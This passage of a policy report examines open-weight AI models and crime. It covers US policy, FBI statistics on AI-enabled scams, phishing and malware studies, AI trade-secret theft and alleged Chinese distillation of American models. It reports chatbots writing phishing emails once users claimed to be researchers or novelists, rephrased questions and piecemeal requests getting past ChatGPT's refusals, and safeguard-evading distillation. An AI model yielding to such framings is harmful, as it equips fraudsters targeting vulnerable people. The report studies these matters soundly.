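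Marginal risk can mislead regulators if they compare each new open model only with those people can already download. Each release may then appear to add little risk, even if several years of releases add a lot. A sensible comparison would therefore also cover what criminals could do if developers had held back the whole recent generation of open models. That is much harder to estimate, particularly when some of those developers are in another country.

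### US policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 called for a study of open "dual-use" models, meaning powerful general models that could also threaten security, but did not restrict open models. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which asked the public for comments. Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, was among the respondents, eight months after the FBI's call. Nothing on the public record suggests that the call prompted the order or the study.

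In its July 2024 report, the NTIA noted that companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft had published the weights of some models, though not always their most advanced. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This position was close to the marginal-risk approach.

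President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and treated them as a way to spread American technology abroad, but left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also called for government evaluations of Chinese models.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security risks of advanced AI, which led to a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quotes three unnamed people who say the scheme leaves out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open models made by American companies. The difference probably matters little in practice, because *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the scheme is meant only for closed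 American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Xinhua adds that open models might face review later if they make a breakthrough. The White House had still not published the rules by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models they cover among the things the public did not know.

FBI official Todd Hemmen also focused on a closed model, Mythos, when he spoke at a conference in July 2026. FedScoop quotes him as saying that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in widely used open-source code and that the bureau had not "seen this operationalized at scale". Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat* presents his speech as a warning about open models, but the only passage it quotes at length is about open-source code, meaning software whose source anyone can read. FedScoop attributes the similar point about "less capable" models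 to Anthropic. The speech is therefore poor evidence of what the FBI thinks about open models.

Washington has paid more attention to where open models come from. Most of the capable ones are Chinese. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, warned the commerce secretary that American companies were coming to depend on them and that they might contain backdoors. The Pentagon had already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton wanted to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He also wanted to support American open models as an alternative.

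In June a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the organisations on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that as of mid-October DeepSeek was still not on the list and there was no general ban on Chinese open models. Congress was considering two narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other named companies, along with any model substantially derived from theirs.

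These measures would protect the government from flaws in the models it uses, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading one. In November the Commerce Department targeted developers instead, with a rule against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced American chips (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule might slow the training of future models, but it cannot affect weights that are already public.

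China's position also weakens the case for an American ban on open release. Hedlin argues that such a ban would leave the world's users with Chinese models and give the United States less influence over their safety. He wants the U.S. government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. A related complaint in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from August was that the administration's unpredictable treatment of American models was giving buyers a reason to choose Chinese open ones.

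The software industry wants the government to regulate what people do with models. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), from a trade group for business software companies, proposes to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". Prosecutors already take this approach to fraud and hacking. It works less well against attackers American police cannot identify or arrest, such as the operator in Zhuhai. On 2 December the group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

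## Later evidence on phishing, malware, scams and foreign acquisition

The officials said in 2023 that fraud and extortion made up most of the criminal use of AI they were seeing, but they gave no figures. The FBI first published a count in April 2026, based on complaints the public filed with its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025.

### Scams

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 percent of the year's 1,008,597. The AI-related complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion total. Investment fraud accounted for 71 percent of those losses.

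| Type of complaint | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
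| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million | 6.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

The breakdown is incomplete. All the FBI's categories, including the smaller ones left out of the table, add up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million. They also fall short of the total for complaints of every kind, though by less. The FBI does not explain either gap.

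In investment fraud, a chat model lets scammers hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, and fake videos of celebrities or executives make the offer look respectable. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks an employee to wire money. A chat model can write the email, and a cloned voice can repeat the request by phone. Calls that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble cost victims more than $5 million in 2025. Some criminals fake a voice or face in online job interviews, usually to get into the employer's network. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were using AI-generated videos to pose as its IC3 staff and cheat people who had already lost money to fraud.

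The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference arises because a large share of AI-related complaints involve investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. For investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. For all other complaints, the corresponding averages were about $14,500 and $13,100.

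The count may be far too low. As CyberScoop pointed out, IC3 knows only about the crimes people report to it. The marketing news site PPC Land explains that analysts applied the AI label only when the complainant mentioned the technology, and victims fooled by a well-made fake have no reason to mention it. In a separate FBI operation in 2025, agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent did not yet know they were being scammed.

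The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and says the difference demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the difference could also exist because most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for unreported crime and estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied a single multiplier to everything. This method may account for victims who never complain, but it cannot account for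 those who complain without realising that the scammer used AI.

The count may also include crimes in which nobody used AI. The FBI defines an AI-related complaint as one whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint from someone who paid for an "AI trading bot" could meet that definition even if the bot did not exist and a person wrote every message. Other victims may only suspect that a voice or photograph was synthetic. Nobody has published a check of how many of the 22,364 complaints involved a working AI system.

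Even an accurate count could not show whether criminals used open or closed models, because victims see the message but not the software that produced it. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* cites three former forced labourers at compounds in Southeast Asia who said they had routinely used ChatGPT, a closed model, to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, who spent about four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand until April 2025, said it was the AI tool scammers used most. Three workers' accounts cannot represent a whole industry, but they suggest that large-scale fraud did not depend on open models.

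### Phishing

The officials said AI made phishing emails more believable. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI had already said the model was useful for some parts of phishing, including drafting the emails.

Research available in 2023 only partly supported the claim. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* reviews two studies from that year in which people clicked less often on emails written by language models than on those written by humans. But the human writers had experience or followed a proven method, so the studies do not show how AI compares with criminals who are unskilled or write poor English. DFRLab expected those criminals to benefit most, along with anyone who wanted to send many customised messages quickly.

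In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Heiding then sent each volunteer several of these. About 11 percent of the volunteers, or roughly 12 people, clicked on a link. They clicked on links in emails written by Meta AI, Grok and Claude, but not in those written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The test was too small to rank the chatbots.

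*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes the 11 percent who clicked on a link as "compromised", a strong word given that nobody asked them for a password or money. The volunteers also knew they would receive emails as part of a behavioural study, which may have made them more careful or more trusting.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group who received emails written by people, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than phishing written by humans. Reuters gives a rough benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent their own employees millions of test emails, 5.8 percent of which fooled the recipient. That figure is a share of emails, while the study's 11 percent is a share of people, who each received several emails. If each volunteer received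 three emails and nobody clicked more than once, the rate per email would be under 4 percent, lower than Proofpoint's.

An earlier study led by Heiding did include a comparison, and found that ChatGPT's emails could be as effective on university students as emails written by people. AI can produce such emails at almost no cost, so they would be useful to a criminal even if they were no better than human-written ones. This supports the officials' description of AI as a "force multiplier" more than their claim that the emails were more believable.

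The Reuters test also showed that the safeguards on hosted chatbots did little to prevent phishing. Most of the chatbots refused when a reporter said the aim was to defraud older people, but complied when the reporter claimed to be a researcher or a novelist. The answers were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking for people's life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. A fraudster who can get a phishing email this easily has little reason to modify an open model, except to avoid a company's monitoring.

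Complaints to IC3 about phishing and spoofing fell by 36 percent, from 298,878 in 2023, the year of the briefing, to 191,561 in 2025. Over the same period, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. The 2023 figure for that group is suspiciously low, at less than 1 percent of all phishing complaints, so much of the increase may come from a change in how IC3 recorded complaints or victims' ages. Reuters, however, cites the first part of the rise, an eightfold increase in 2024, as a sign of older people's vulnerability.

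### Malware

DFRLab's experiment is a useful check on the official's claim that AI had lowered technical barriers because it ran in June 2023, a month before the call. Over a week, four people played online games that teach basic hacking. Three had never written code, and one had three years' experience. They solved some levels with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and others with Google Search and other websites. The researchers recorded how long each level took, how hard the participants found it and what they thought of each tool.

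ChatGPT helped most with small, well-defined tasks. Participants who needed a command to find a file on a server got one from ChatGPT much faster than by searching the web. It was less helpful when they did not know what to ask. Its safeguards often blocked broad questions about breaking into a website, though rephrasing a question usually worked.

ChatGPT's mistakes were hard for beginners to spot. In one task, participants had to recover the original text from a scrambled value. ChatGPT returned a string with 25 of the 30 characters in the right place, including those at the start and end, so it looked correct. A wrong answer of this kind misled one participant for more than an hour.

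The experiment had only four participants, so it cannot give a reliable estimate of how much ChatGPT helped. The participants practised finding files and exploiting websites and did not write malware. Still, the results fit the official's account fairly well, including the admission that AI was imperfect at generating code, but fit less well with the idea that a complete novice could carry out an attack with ChatGPT's help.

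DFRLab's review of other people's tests supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT refused direct requests for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Users could get the components by asking separately for code that finds files and code that encrypts them, but only if they already knew what ransomware does. Criminals without that knowledge could buy finished ransomware from other criminals, so AI was not their only way to get it.

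Researchers had also built a prototype of polymorphic malware that used ChatGPT to generate new malicious code each time it ran and kept that code only in the computer's memory. One security product reportedly failed to detect it. Other researchers replied that modern defences also monitor a program's behaviour, which changing the code does not hide.

This evidence is about GPT-3.5, and AI agents that carry out most of an intrusion have since lowered the barrier much further. IC3's figures show little of that change, because companies often report attacks directly to FBI field offices or not at all, and victims can rarely tell who or what wrote the code. IC3 received 893 malware complaints in 2025, up from 659 in 2023, and only 42 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

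### Arrests and prosecutions

The FBI's annual report gives no count of AI-related prosecutions. It describes about 175 arrests in India in 2025 in joint operations against fraudulent call centres, a series of arrests in San Diego over a scam that took more than $40 million from older people, and an international operation against the BlackSuit ransomware group. The FBI does not connect any of these cases with AI, but that is weak evidence that the suspects didn't use it, since charges seldom name the tools used.

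Some newer laws explicitly mention AI. Texas, for example, has made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages. Charges under such laws would be easier to count, but they would not show whether the defendant had used an open model.

### Theft, recruitment and investment

The officials described three main ways foreign states can acquire American AI technology. Hackers can copy model weights or source code from a company's network. A foreign company can recruit an engineer who knows how a system works and may bring confidential files. An investor can lawfully buy a stake in an American firm and use it to learn about the firm's technology or influence its decisions.

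The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, shows how the second route can work. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's confidential AI information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government, and wrote that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

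Ding had therefore finished the uploads three months before the FBI's call, though the authorities did not arrest him until March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had thrown out part of the verdict. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets.

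The ruling matters for the officials' claim because that claim was about efforts by states. The case shows that one employee could take a large amount of valuable AI technology and offer it to investors in China, but it doesn't show that he was working for the Chinese government.

In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a firm that invests in Chinese start-ups. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, described the theft as apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms. That was enough for the sanctions, since the law behind them covers significant thefts of trade secrets and does not require proof of espionage. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

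There is less detail about the other two routes. Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code, but the hackers they described had many different motives and were not only Chinese spies. The Ding case involved investors in China rather than a Chinese stake in an American company, so it is not an example of the investment route the officials had in mind.

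### Distillation

By 2026 the main American complaint was about distillation, which the officials are not reported to have mentioned in 2023. To distill a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own weaker model on them, adjusting the weaker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the same answers. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models.

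A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, and can run it at once. A developer who distils the model uses its answers to train an imitation, without ever seeing the weights. The developer has to pay for that training, and the imitation is best at the kinds of task the prompts covered. But the developer can collect the answers as a customer, without breaking into a network. The model's owner can look for suspicious patterns in those requests, but can't monitor how a stolen copy is used.

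In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Richman's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* reports that Kratsios's memo to federal agencies described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts designed to get past safeguards. Kratsios acknowledged that the resulting models did not fully match the originals, but said they let foreign companies offer comparable products much more cheaply. The administration promised to share information with American AI companies and help them detect such campaigns.

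The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. According to AP's *China Stealing American AI?* (2026), the advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said that Chinese developers had been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* explains that they also used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' restrictions. The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government directed it.

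The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which said three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but it can see its own records, and casual use is unlikely to explain numbers this large. The figures do not establish the agencies' further claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of text, the total would be 16 billion, compared with the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training. Later stages need much less data, so 16 billion tokens could still improve a model's coding or reasoning considerably.

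Distillation also connects the officials' warnings about China and open models. All four companies named in the advisory have published the weights of some of their models. If they distilled abilities from Claude or GPT into those models, anyone can now download the result, including criminals whom Anthropic and OpenAI would have blocked. Kratsios said that distillation lets developers deliberately remove safeguards. Safeguards may also be lost unintentionally, since a model trained on answers about coding does not automatically learn when to refuse.

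China rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed that progress to China's own technological strength, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and called for more cooperation. As reported, neither the embassy nor Mao addressed the alleged accounts and resellers. The four companies did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.
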